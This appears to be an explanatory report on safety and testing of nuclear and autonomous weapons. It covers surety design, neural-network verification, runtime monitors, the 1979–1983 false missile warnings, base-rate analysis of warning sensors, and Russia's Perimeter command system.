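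### How nuclear weapons designers argue for one in a billion

Nuclear surety is the US military's term for keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under proper control. Since 1968, its design criteria have limited the probability of an accidental nuclear detonation to one in a billion per weapon lifetime in normal conditions, and one in a million per accident, such as a crash or fire. For 4,000 weapons, the first limit allows a chance of about one in 250,000 that any of them ever detonates by accident in normal conditions.

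The safety argument rests on a few physical barriers rather than on crashing three million bombers as a test. In modern designs, a metal enclosure isolates the detonators from stray electricity. The firing current can enter only through switches called strong links, which close only after receiving a particular sequence of 24 signals of two kinds. A random sequence has a one in 2²⁴ chance of matching, or about one in 17 million, and a wrong signal locks the switch.

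Fire could eventually destroy the enclosure and the switches, so designers add a weak link. This is a part the weapon needs to detonate, such as a capacitor, built to stop working at a lower temperature than the strong links. As a fire heats the weapon, the weak link fails first and the weapon can no longer detonate.

Engineers can heat, crush and shock each of these parts separately. Suppose each of two barriers goes through 3,000 trials without a failure, which bounds its failure rate at one in 1,000. If the barriers fail independently, the chance that both fail is roughly one in a million. Testing them separately takes 6,000 trials, instead of the three million needed to test them together. Independence is an assumption here as well, but designers can give it physical grounds by using different mechanisms, materials and locations for the barriers.

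The resulting figures are still based on argument rather than measurement, and earlier designs fell well short of them. In 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over North Carolina, and one of its hydrogen bombs went through most of its arming steps. Parker Jones, a safety supervisor at Sandia National Laboratories, later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe. In 1990 a panel led by the physicist Sidney Drell told Congress that, according to new computer models, some warheads were more likely to detonate accidentally than designers had believed.

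A learned classifier has no part that corresponds to a strong link. All its weights contribute to every output, so engineers can't test its parts separately and multiply their failure probabilities. No law of physics makes a school bus score lower than a tank the way heat makes a capacitor fail. Designers can put physical barriers around the classifier, such as an arming switch that closes only after a certain distance. These can justify a low estimated probability of an explosion at the launch site, but they don't reduce the chance that the weapon selects the wrong vehicle once it is armed.

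### Simulation

Simulating three million flights costs little. Engineers can also find uncommon failures much faster than with random trials by concentrating on difficult cases and then adjusting the result for how rare those cases are. When testers check a change, the directive calls for modelling and simulation whenever feasible.

The rule of three then gives a bound on failures in the simulator. To apply that bound to a real weapon, engineers need to know how often the weapon behaves differently from the simulator. They can learn that only from real trials, so they still need many of them. Simulation is very good for finding failures but much weaker as evidence that none remain. A simulation of Patriot, for example, would have predicted the loss of the Tornado only if somebody had thought to include the same combination of faults.

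### Proofs about neural networks

A formal proof covers every input in a defined range, so it avoids the counting problem. Software usually builds such a proof by following ranges of values through the network. For example, if two inputs each lie between 0.4 and 0.6, their difference lies between −0.2 and 0.2. A common type of artificial neuron replaces negative values with zero, so its output for that difference lies between 0 and 0.2. The software repeats this for each layer and checks whether the final range excludes the forbidden answer.

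The ranges become too loose after several layers, so the software splits the problem into cases by whether each neuron's input is positive or negative. A network with 300 such neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. Practical tools have to rule out almost all of them in large groups.

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford used a tool called Reluplex on 45 networks of that size, built for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. They proved, for example, that under certain conditions a network would not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was directly ahead and approaching. They also found inputs for which some other desired properties failed. Later tools, such as alpha-beta-CROWN, can prove properties of some image networks with millions of weights, usually about how they respond to very small changes to one picture. Large language models are far larger,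 with billions of weights.

The main obstacle, however, is probably defining the right answer rather than the size of the network. The ACAS Xu networks had five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and its speed, and engineers could write down what the right answer should be. Nobody can write a formula that identifies every image of a tank among all possible combinations of 1.23 million brightness values. Proofs about image networks therefore tend to show only that the answer stays the same when one picture changes slightly, which is the same limited guarantee that randomised smoothing provides.

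Proofs look more useful for software that classifies radar tracks, where the inputs are quantities such as speed and altitude. Engineers could prove that a network never labels anything below a certain speed as a ballistic missile. If the usual account is right, even this would not have saved the F/A-18 in 2003, because the proof would not cover errors in the sensor data, and the false track would presumably have had a missile's speed.

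### Monitors that override a complex controller

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described another approach in 2001. A complex controller runs the system most of the time. Before each action, a simple monitor checks whether a simple backup controller could still recover the system if the complex controller went ahead. If it couldn't, the backup takes over. Engineers then need strong evidence only about the monitor and the backup, which are small enough to test thoroughly or prove correct.

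US F-16 fighters have had a system of this kind since 2014, in which the human pilot is the complex controller. Software compares the aircraft's predicted path with a terrain map. If a crash is imminent and the pilot hasn't reacted, the software rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. The Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots.

A monitor is well suited to enforcing the directive's limits on time and area. A drone could disable its own warhead outside a permitted zone. Spoofing might give it a false position, but a timer would provide a second barrier that doesn't depend on navigation. Ignoring wind, a drone that flies at 20 metres per second and shuts itself off after five minutes can't attack anything more than about 6 km from its launch point.

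Such a monitor can't check what the target is. Enforcing a rule against attacking ambulances would require another classifier to recognise them, with its own error rate. The monitor also needs a safe action to fall back on. An attack drone can usually break off, but an air-defence battery that holds fire while a missile approaches may lose its crew. Monitors are therefore most useful for keeping an attack within limits that a person has set, and much less useful for air defence.

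### Fewer testers and faster approval

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation from 94 people to 46 and ended its contractor support. Congress created the office in 1983 to judge independently whether weapons work. Hegseth expected to save more than $300 million a year and called much of the office's work redundant, since the military services run their own tests.

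The directive relies on this office, whose director oversees the standards for realistic testing, approves test plans for the largest programmes, and decides what additional testing follows a change. With half the staff, the office presumably has to examine fewer weapons or examine them less closely, but there is no good public measure of the effect yet.

The Pentagon has also tried to speed up buying. In July 2026 Lauren Williams reported in *Under new management* that Hegseth had ordered a single manager for uncrewed systems, who reports directly to the department's leaders. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that new guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software" took effect on 8 September. In October Hegseth issued a directive to speed up work on counter-drone weapons. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*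 (Vincent, 2026) reports that a corrected version followed in November, aimed at the lengthy approval processes for buying and fielding them.

The largest change is a planned Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a 30 November memo that sets 1 October 2027 as the date for an initial capability. The Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January. A new combatant command needs congressional authorisation, but the memo's signatories wrote that the secretary could delegate existing authorities if Congress had not passed legislation.

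The directive remains in force, and its testing requirements apply whatever route a programme takes to buy a weapon. But programmes are under pressure to test in less time. If a programme cuts its independent trials from 3,000 to 300 to meet a deadline, the best upper bound it can show on the weapon's failure rate rises from one in 1,000 to one in 100.

### The cost of waiting

Delay can also kill people. In January 2024 a drone killed three American soldiers at Tower 22, an outpost in Jordan that reportedly had electronic defences but no weapon designed to shoot drones down. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* criticises the "lagging pace" at which the military buys new technology and how slowly it applies battlefield lessons. An army that takes a year to approve each update may be using software that its enemy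 has already learned to defeat.

If a counter-drone gun would prevent two deaths a month, delaying it five months for a longer test would lead to ten deaths. The delay is justified only if the extra testing prevents more than ten deaths, for instance by avoiding three wrongful attacks on helicopters with five people aboard each. The gun should probably go into service early at an isolated outpost with little friendly air traffic, but the longer test could easily be justified near a busy air base.

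An army can sometimes avoid the choice by fielding the gun with a human in the loop and recording what it would have done in automatic mode. If 50 guns each observed 1,000 friendly aircraft a day, they would make three million observations in 60 days, in real conditions and while already protecting people. The software would have to stay unchanged throughout, and repeated observations of the same aircraft would count for less than observations of different aircraft. The recordings also can't show how an enemy would behave after learning that the guns had begun to fire by themselves.

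## False warnings of missile attack from 1979 to 1983

Missile-warning systems have been in real use since about 1960, far longer than any trial of an autonomous weapon, but no nuclear attack has occurred in that time, so every warning of one has been false. Three of the most serious failures came within four years. In November 1979 simulated data entered the live American system, in June 1980 a failed chip put random missile counts on American screens, and in September 1983 Soviet satellites mistook sunlight on clouds for rocket motors. Many of the White House and Pentagon memos about the American failures are now public, so historians can follow them almost minute by minute. Accounts of the Soviet failure rest mainly on what one officer, Stanislav Petrov, said years later.

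### How often the American system raised an alarm

In 1979 four American command posts watched for missiles: NORAD, inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado; Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles; the Pentagon's command centre; and its alternate in Maryland. The warning satellites and the main radars for submarine-launched missiles sent their data directly to all four. The other radars sent theirs only to NORAD, whose computers analysed all the data and sent the results to the other three posts. An officer at SAC therefore had two sets of displays, one fed directly by some of the sensors and one fed by NORAD.

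Duty officers held a missile display conference when data needed a closer look. This conference ranked below the threat assessment and missile attack conferences. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) give the surviving counts of these conferences in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*.

| Type of conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
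| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

There were about four routine conferences a day in 1979 and twelve a day in 1980, and a possible threat came up roughly every four days. Satellites often detected heat sources that were not threatening missiles. NORAD estimated that faults in computers and communications equipment caused another two or three false indications a year. Nobody kept records of these false indications before June 1980.

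Two of the four threat assessment conferences were triggered by real objects. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) describes joining one by telephone at 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979, when he was military assistant to Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. One of three West Coast radars indicated "with high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile, which would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The duty officer considered bringing in Brzezinski and the defense secretary. But no second radar confirmed the track, and the predicted time of impact passed. The radar had detected an old rocket body falling out of orbit.

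The other came on 15 March 1980, when the Soviet Union launched missiles from near the Kuril Islands in an exercise. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) states that the possible paths of one missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The threat assessment conference ended after five minutes, once it was clear that the missiles would land in Kamchatka.

### Simulated data on live screens

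On 9 November 1979, screens at American command posts showed a mass Soviet attack. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong training tape. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the data came from software that simulated an attack to test NORAD's computers, and it somehow reached the live display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that investigators could not reproduce the fault.

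The screens showed 1,400 missiles, according to the National Security Archive. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, writes that operators saw the unmistakable pattern of an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and missile silos. The pattern came from a scenario that was written to look real.

Defense Secretary Harold Brown described how officers checked the warning in a memo to Carter, which is attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that the satellites were working normally and had detected no launches. The radars had not detected any submarine-launched missiles either, although NORAD's display showed more than 200 on their way. Brown wrote that the officers dismissed the warning in under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives the time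 as eight minutes.

By then ten fighters had taken off, and so had the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard. Brown told Carter that nobody had ordered the nuclear forces to a higher alert. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes missile crews strapping themselves into their chairs, which they may have done in response to the warning alone.

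Brown also assured Carter that NORAD had "eliminated" the possibility of a recurrence by forbidding anyone to connect the test computer without notice. Memos in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describe how test data entered the system as real on two consecutive days four months later. On 5 March a radar's computer matched a simulated target to a real one. On 6 March a switch at a satellite ground station in Australia was in the wrong position. The memos differ on whether the operator there made the mistake or received a wrong order. Officers were expecting tests both times and recognised the errors quickly. NORAD eventually moved its software testing to a separate site, which cost $16 million, according to the congressional auditors' report *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (GAO, 1981).

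### A chip that wrote 2s

The next failure began on 28 May 1980, when SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds and the alternate command centre in Maryland showed 9,000. Nobody acted on the warning, but NORAD began a technical investigation.

Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, reconstructed the events of 3 June on his blog, Russian strategic nuclear forces (2023), using documents that often conflict. The table follows his account, starting at about 2:25 a.m. Washington time.

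| Minutes after the first display | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | SAC's screen shows 2 submarine-launched missiles, then 200 |
| 2 | SAC orders bomber and tanker crews to start their engines |
| 6 | SAC's screen, which had cleared, shows 2,020 intercontinental missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 submarine-launched missiles |
| 14 | The Pentagon opens a missile display conference |
| 24 | The Pentagon raises it to a threat assessment conference |
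| 26 | Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 29 | NORAD formally reports no attack |
| 32 | The conference ends |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

Brown told Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) that at one point the screen showed 220 missiles that had all "already impacted". Officers had good reason to disbelieve this because the displays fed directly by the sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and the command posts had different numbers. Brown wrote in *False Missile Alerts* (1980) that they recognised the indication as false within two or three minutes.

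Yet it took another half hour to end the alert. Hart and Goldwater accept that the duty officer called the higher-level conference to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig considers this explanation far too generous. If all the command posts knew the data were wrong, they could have ended the incident much earlier, without starting a procedure that put an aircraft in the air.

NORAD continuously sent a message to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A 46-cent chip in the communications equipment began replacing some of the zeros with 2s. NORAD's own screen received its data by another route, so it never showed the false missiles, and NORAD had no display of what it was sending to the other command posts.

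Podvig points out that stray 2s do not explain the 9,000 missiles of 28 May. Brown also told Carter that NORAD could not make the chip fail again in tests, though Ford Aerospace, a contractor, concluded that the chip was the cause. NORAD had returned its computers to their earlier configuration to reproduce the fault, and the fault recurred on 6 June. New software meant to block false messages failed to do so. SAC's screen showed 2,000 missiles, the Pentagon's showed 6 and the alternate centre's showed 2,020. SAC's crews started their engines again, and the alert lasted 17 minutes.

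NORAD then switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software. It later changed the format of the test message, added error-checking and installed a display of outgoing warnings. The White House fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) circulated after the 3 June alarm describes a simpler measure, a permanently open telephone line between the command posts. SAC's duty officer, who had been instructed to alert the bombers on any indication of attack, was told to first compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data under most conditions.

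Brown explained the reason for the old instruction. SAC had kept some armed bombers in the air in the 1950s and 1960s, and it could keep them on the ground in 1980 only because crews would prepare to take off on any warning, however doubtful. The instruction led to false starts, but it let SAC end the airborne patrols, which had their own risk of nuclear accidents.

In a well-known story, Brzezinski wakes at 3 a.m. to hear that 250 Soviet missiles are coming, and then 2,200. He learns that the alarm is false a minute before he means to call Carter. Former CIA director Robert Gates, quoted by the National Security Archive, dated this to November 1979, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?* dates it to 3 June 1980. If the call happened as Gates told it, the hour and the numbers fit June much better.

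### Sunlight on clouds

The Soviet Oko satellites monitored American missile fields in turn from about 32,000 km above northern Europe. They viewed the fields at a shallow angle across the edge of the Earth, so that a rising missile would appear against black space instead of bright clouds. Forden and colleagues think the sensors also detected only infrared wavelengths that hot carbon dioxide or water vapour emits strongly and that the lower atmosphere absorbs. As a result, a satellite could not detect a missile until it had climbed at least 10 km.

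Shortly after midnight in Moscow on 26 September 1983, the satellite Cosmos 1382 was near the top of its orbit. According to the reconstruction by Forden and colleagues, the satellite, the Malmstrom missile base in Montana and the Sun were almost in line. High clouds over Malmstrom probably reflected sunlight toward the satellite, and they were above much of the air that should have absorbed the reflected light. The viewing geometry normally kept sunlight out of the sensor, but this time it sent a concentrated beam into the sensor, and the computer reported five launches, one after another.

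Petrov commanded the bunker that received the satellite data. He reasoned that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles. By his own account, he telephoned his superiors after two minutes and told them that the alarm was false. Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It* adds that he also considered that ground radars showed no sign of attack. This was weak evidence at that point, because the radars could detect warheads only about 15 minutes before impact and would have shown nothing after two minutes even in a real attack.

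Engineers later rewrote the software to filter out such reflections. From 1984 the Soviet Union also seems to have kept a satellite over the eastern Atlantic as a backup. Sunlight that blinds one of two widely separated satellites is unlikely to blind the other.

### Whether Petrov prevented a war

Podvig co-wrote the 2000 article, which calls the incident "all but disastrous", but he has since become more sceptical of the common claim that Petrov saved the world from a nuclear war that a computer was about to start. His *Did Stanislav Petrov save the world in 1983?* (Russian strategic nuclear forces, 2022) argues that the Soviet Union did not plan to launch on warning. An alarm could at most have led the General Staff to issue a preliminary command that prepared the forces to retaliate. They would have launched only after nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. The computer also sent its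 alarm up the chain of command automatically, and at least three more levels would have assessed it.

*The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), from the PIR Center, a Moscow think tank, quotes a retired general, Vasily Lata, as saying that Oko was still on trial and not yet connected to the command system. Forden and colleagues, however, write that it had been connected that year. The article also notes that Petrov's accounts of the night varied between interviews. Podvig still thinks Petrov deserves praise. Petrov had to contradict a system whose designers were proud that computers did the assessing, and he couldn't know what would follow if he confirmed the alarm.

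One good judgement is little evidence that people are safer than machines in this job. People eventually judged all six false alarms correctly, including the five American ones already described (3 October, 9 November, 15 March, 3 June and 6 June). But if they had only a 61% chance of being right each time, they would still get all six right about 5% of the time. People also caused or prolonged several of the American incidents. Someone set the switch wrongly in March 1980, and SAC started its aircraft engines on 6 June while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault.

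The American officers could check satellite and radar data that had not passed through the faulty equipment, while Petrov relied on a theory that a real war would start with a massive attack. His theory led him to the right conclusion that night, but it would have led to the wrong one in Colorado in 1979, when the screens falsely showed a massive attack. It would also fail if a war began with a few missiles meant to blind the radars.

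All six cases test only whether people reject a false alarm. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the same officers would have recognised a real attack if stray data had come before it, but that cannot be determined from any record.

### Why nearly every alarm is false

Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is 1 in 10 million, or about one attack in 27,000 years. Suppose also that a sensor detects 99% of attacks and gives one false alarm every 1,000 days. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the true chance of an attack. In 10 million days there would be about 10,000 false alarms and one real attack, so about 1 in 10,000 alarms would be real.

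The general formula, with *a* for the daily chance of an attack, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the daily chance of a false alarm, is

P(attack given an alarm) = *da* / (*da* + *f*(1 − *a*))

Statisticians call *a* the base rate. When it is this small, even an excellent sensor produces almost nothing but false alarms.

If a second sensor has the same performance and its errors are independent, an alarm from both sensors is much more likely to mean a real attack than an alarm from one. Both sensors detect a real attack 98% of the time (0.99²), and both give a false alarm on the same day only once in a million days. The chance that a joint alarm means an attack rises to about 9%. If 1% of false alarms come from a common cause that affects both sensors, however, these produce a joint false alarm every 100,000 days, ten times as often as coincidence does, and the chance that a joint alarm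 means an attack falls below 1%.

The table also includes a crisis in which the chance of attack is 1 in 100,000 a day. In the last row, engineers have cut each sensor's own errors to a tenth but have not changed the common cause.

| Arrangement | One false alarm every | Chance of a real attack, ordinary day | Chance of a real attack, crisis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One sensor | 1,000 days | 0.01% | 1% |
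| Two independent sensors | 2,700 years | 9% | 91% |
| Two sensors, 1% common cause | 250 years | 0.9% | 47% |
| Same, with a tenth of the separate errors | 270 years | 1.0% | 49% |

Making each sensor ten times better barely changes the result, because nearly all the remaining joint alarms come from the shared fault. In the crisis column, a commander who believed the sensors were independent would be 91% sure of an attack when the evidence supported only 47%.

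The calculation considers only whether an alarm occurred, but what the alarm shows also matters. Petrov's argument can be put in numbers. If half of false alarms show fewer than ten missiles and only one real attack in a hundred would begin that way, a display of five missiles cuts the odds of an attack by a factor of 50. A display of 1,400 missiles raises the odds.

The American requirement for both infrared and radar evidence protects against false readings from either type of sensor. In November 1979 and June 1980, the false data entered after the sensors, in the computers and communication lines that carried their results. The second route from the sensors to the screens protected the Americans. A country can also lose one type of sensor. A December 2025 post listed in the *Blog archive* of the website Russian strategic nuclear forces describes the satellite part of Russia's warning system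 as "not in good shape". Without working satellites, Russia would have to rely on radars alone.

### What machine learning could improve

The most promising use of a neural network is to recognize clutter, meaning anything natural that resembles a missile. The American satellites that Forden and colleagues described in 2000 scanned the Earth every ten seconds, so a motor burning for three minutes would appear in about 18 scans. During that time a missile's plume brightens, moves and goes out, while a reflection from a cloud changes with the angle of the Sun. A neural network could learn many such differences from recordings, including some that engineers would not have thought to write as rules.

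Tracking software has to match the points in successive scans that belong to the same missile. This is easy for a single test launch but hard for hundreds of missiles rising from neighbouring silos. Fusion software combines data from different sensors, for example by checking whether a radar track leads back to the place and time of an infrared detection. Machine learning could improve both tracking and fusion.

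A better clutter filter based on machine learning might have prevented the 1983 alarm if its training data had included reflections from high clouds near an equinox. A hand-written rule could have done the same by ignoring weak detections whenever the Sun, a missile field and the satellite were in line. Machine learning would have done little about the faulty chip in 1980, which corrupted the message after the analysis. It might have made the 1979 false alarm worse, because a network trained on simulated attacks would probably have classified a simulated attack as real with high confidence.

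Satellites have recorded decades of data without a mass attack, so engineers can check a network's false-alarm rate fairly well. By the rule of three, about eight years of recordings without a false alarm would show that the rate is below one in 1,000 days, at least for conditions like those in the recordings. To train the network to detect a mass attack and test its detection rate, developers have to simulate one, including any damage to the satellites and radars, and the network will learn whatever they assumed.

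### The case for better processing

The best argument for using AI in missile warning is that a warning system almost always shows no attack, and leaders need to be able to believe it. Forden and colleagues write that the most important function of the American satellites had been to assure policymakers that nobody had launched missiles.

Forden and colleagues give the example of a Norwegian-American research rocket that Russian radars detected on 25 January 1995. Its speed, altitude and discarded stages resembled those of a Trident submarine missile, and it crossed the path that American land-based missiles would take to Moscow. A single Trident could have been launched to blind the radars before a larger attack. President Boris Yeltsin helped assess the alarm. Forden and colleagues argue that Russian leaders could rule out a larger attack by land-based missiles because Russian satellites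 monitoring the American missile fields detected no launches, and this information made a mistaken launch less likely.

Fewer false alarms would also reduce the danger that officers stop paying attention, since holding twelve conferences a day could get them used to dismissing warnings. Brown told Carter that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms cause anyone to ignore a real one. The other side may also notice when crews start their engines in response to a false alarm. After the 1979 alarm, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

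Better processing could also gain some time, though probably less than its supporters hope. In the half-hour timeline for a Russian missile, software that cut the three-minute conference to one minute would give the president twelve minutes to decide instead of ten. The radar still could not detect a warhead before it rose over the horizon. Planners could gain about ten minutes by relying on the satellites alone, but they would then have a false alarm every 1,000 days, as the first row of the table shows.

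### New common causes

Machine learning could also create faults shared by two sensors, making the second much less useful. If one company trains the infrared and radar classifiers on the same simulation of a Russian attack, a mistake in the simulation can cause errors in both. The sensors would still detect different physical signals, but the software that interprets their data would no longer be independent.

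All the evidence passes through the fusion software, so a fault there can affect every screen at once, as the chip fault did in 1980. If the software also assumes that its inputs are independent, it will be overconfident in the way the crisis column shows. GAO's records suggest that such a system is hard to keep consistent even without machine learning. In 1985 GAO found that false events "have not stopped" and that the computers at NORAD and other command centres did not process data identically.

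Different computers can help catch errors. On 3 June 1980, the command posts' conflicting numbers were one clue that the warning was false. That clue would have disappeared if every post had received the same assessment from one model. Podvig asks what would have happened if SAC's screen had shown an AI's assessment instead of a number. A telephone call to NORAD might not have resolved the question if nobody there knew how the software had reached its conclusion. Automation bias would also have made the call less likely.

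These objections apply to some uses of AI much more than others. A clutter filter on one satellite, with the unfiltered data still available on a separate screen, adds little shared risk and could prevent a false warning like the one in 1983. A single model that replaces the separate displays would remove the kind of evidence that showed the 1979 and 1980 warnings were false. The unfiltered data also has to reach officers through separate equipment, and they need regular practice reading it. Otherwise, they can't use it to check the model's output.

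## Perimeter and Poseidon, two automated parts of Russia's nuclear forces

The officers who rejected false warnings in 1979 and 1980 could telephone other command posts. Soviet planners also had to prepare for a real attack that left no leader able to answer. In the 1970s they devised Perimeter, a system for ordering nuclear retaliation after the leaders had died or lost contact with their forces. Russia has since developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater vehicle with a nuclear warhead, which could travel for days out of contact with its commanders. The designers of both systems had to decide in advance what each should do when it receives no orders.

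### How Perimeter works

In the late 1970s, as NATO prepared to put Pershing II missiles in Europe, Soviet leaders began to fear a strike that would kill them before they could respond, the journalist David Hoffman told Daily Kos (2009). Vitalii Kataev, a Communist Party defence official, thought the leaders in Moscow were the Pershings' only possible targets, because the missiles could not reach most Soviet silos. His remark appears in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, a collection of interviews for the Pentagon (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995).

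*The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book that Pavel Podvig edited, gives the conditions for retaliation without a direct order from the top. Combined with its description of Perimeter, they make a sequence of five steps:

1. Early in a crisis, the supreme commander authorises a command post to order retaliation if it loses contact with him.
2. Equipment confirms that the post can no longer reach him.
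3. Detectors register nuclear explosions on national territory from seismic shocks and other effects.
4. The post launches command rockets, which carry radio transmitters.
5. The rockets broadcast the launch order and unlocking codes over the missile fields for 20 to 50 minutes. Missiles in silos can then launch without any action by their own crews.

The Soviet Union tested the radio chain on 13 November 1984, according to *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993), an article based on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system. The General Staff sent a "fail deadly" message, containing part of the unlocking codes, from a simulated war room in Leningrad to a radio station near Moscow. The station sent a launch order to a command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket relayed the order from space to an SS-18 missile in Kazakhstan, which flew to Kamchatka. The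 test could show that the order got through, but not whether the detectors would recognise a nuclear attack.

Colonel Valery Yarynich, a communications specialist, had the job of perfecting Perimeter, which West Hawaii Today (2012) describes as "partially automatic". It went on duty in 1985 according to the newspaper, or in 1986 according to *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (Ryabikhin, 2019).

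### Whether a person has to decide

Accounts differ on how much human control Perimeter leaves over a launch. Its nickname, Dead Hand, suggests that it launches by itself. Blair came close to describing it that way, writing that a small team had to carry out "certain mechanical procedures" and that the rest was automatic. In Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* (2009), which draws on Yarynich's account, a few duty officers in a deep bunker make the final decision. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, writes that nobody outside knows how much freedom the operators would have.

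A crew is a real safeguard only if it may refuse to launch when the conditions are met. Even then, the officers would have little information on which to base a refusal, since they would have lost contact with their leaders and would depend on the system's own detectors. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a similar problem.

Soviet engineers did design versions that needed no such decision. Viktor Surikov, a missile specialist, told Hines and colleagues in 1993 that he and his subordinates had designed a trigger with seismic, light and radiation sensors. It would have launched the command rockets if the leaders were dead or unable to communicate. Two of his superiors approved the idea, but Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev rejected it, and the trigger "was never realized". The 2001 chapter describes another rejected plan, in which the command rockets would launch after a set time unless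 somebody sent an order to stop. The planners worried that a stop order might not get through.

The main evidence for a fully automatic version is an interview from December 1992. Colonel General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the missile forces, told Hines and colleagues that a system was in place to launch all the remaining missiles automatically, even if every leader and command centre were gone. He said it was switched off and would be activated only in a crisis.

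There are good reasons to doubt Korobushin's account. The record of his interview comes from notes, and Surikov named him as the adviser who had recommended rejecting the trigger. In 1985 Oleg Belyakov, who headed the party's department for military industry, complained that a proposal for a fully automated system was not getting enough attention, which would be odd if the country already had one. Korobushin may also have meant only that crews at the missile silos did not need to press a button, which agrees with the other accounts. Podvig concludes that the command system never operated in the automatic mode, and that seems the best reading of the evidence.

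Much less is known about Perimeter today. Ryabikhin reports that the commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakayev, confirmed in 2011 that it existed and was on duty. Ryabikhin also mentions unconfirmed claims that its central component uses artificial intelligence, which could mean anything from a neural network to a list of rules like the three conditions. In 2020 President Putin told officials to keep upgrading nuclear command and control "no matter how modern and advanced they may be today", according to The Moscow Times (2020). Podvig thinks the basic procedures have probably stayed the same.

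### Telling destruction from a broken link

A command post can lose contact with the leadership because the leaders are dead or because a cable has broken. Waiting helps to distinguish the two, because ordinary faults usually end. If these faults last ten minutes on average, and the chance that one lasts longer than *T* minutes is e^(−*T*/10), a post that waits 30 minutes will mistake about 5% of them for the loss of the leadership, and a post that waits an hour will mistake about 0.25%. But if there has been an attack, later warheads may destroy the post or the rockets during the extra half hour.

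Requiring the system to detect nuclear explosions as well helps much more. Suppose that in a crisis there is a 1% chance of a long silence while the leaders are alive, and a one in 10,000 chance that the detectors falsely report explosions. If the two are independent, they coincide in one crisis in a million. In a conventional war they might not be independent, because bombing could both cut the cables and shake the seismic detectors. If a false report of explosions accompanies 1% of long silences, the two coincide in one crisis in 10,000. Radiation sensors reduce this danger, since conventional bombs produce no burst of radiation.

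No sensor can determine who caused an explosion or why. If a Russian warhead went off by accident in Moscow, or terrorists exploded one there, the detectors would correctly register a nuclear explosion and the leadership would be silent. All the conditions for retaliation would be met, but retaliating against the United States would be a terrible mistake. Podvig writes that Soviet leaders might have chosen not to respond to a single nuclear explosion, presumably because they would have taken it for an accident. A rule that counts any explosion as an attack leaves no room for that judgment, which a duty officer could make.

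According to Podvig, the designers of the Soviet command system wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. Asteroids a kilometre across hit the Earth about once every 500,000 years. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets even that standard would take about 1.5 million years of operation without a failure. The designers must have relied on analysis, and outsiders cannot check it.

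### Whether Perimeter let leaders wait

Yarynich thought Perimeter made nuclear war less likely. A leader who receives a warning and expects to die within minutes has a strong reason to launch at once. If he knows somebody can retaliate after his death, he can activate the system and wait to find out whether the warning is real.

Soviet radars could confirm an attack only about 15 minutes before impact, which left little time to respond. Waiting for explosions before retaliating avoids relying on fallible warning data but means accepting heavy losses. Podvig cites a Soviet document that assumed only about 15% of mobile missile launchers would survive an attack, but the military thought those could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

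It is less clear that Soviet leaders would have waited. Surikov said the basic Soviet plan was to strike first in a crisis, because well-informed leaders did not believe their forces and communications could survive an attack and respond effectively. Korobushin denied that anyone on the Soviet side was capable of starting a nuclear war, but said the forces had prepared to launch before the American missiles landed. Podvig, by contrast, describes a procedure that relied on detecting explosions, although from the early 1980s the Soviet Union worked on launching while an attack was under way. No leader is known to have activated Perimeter in a crisis and waited.

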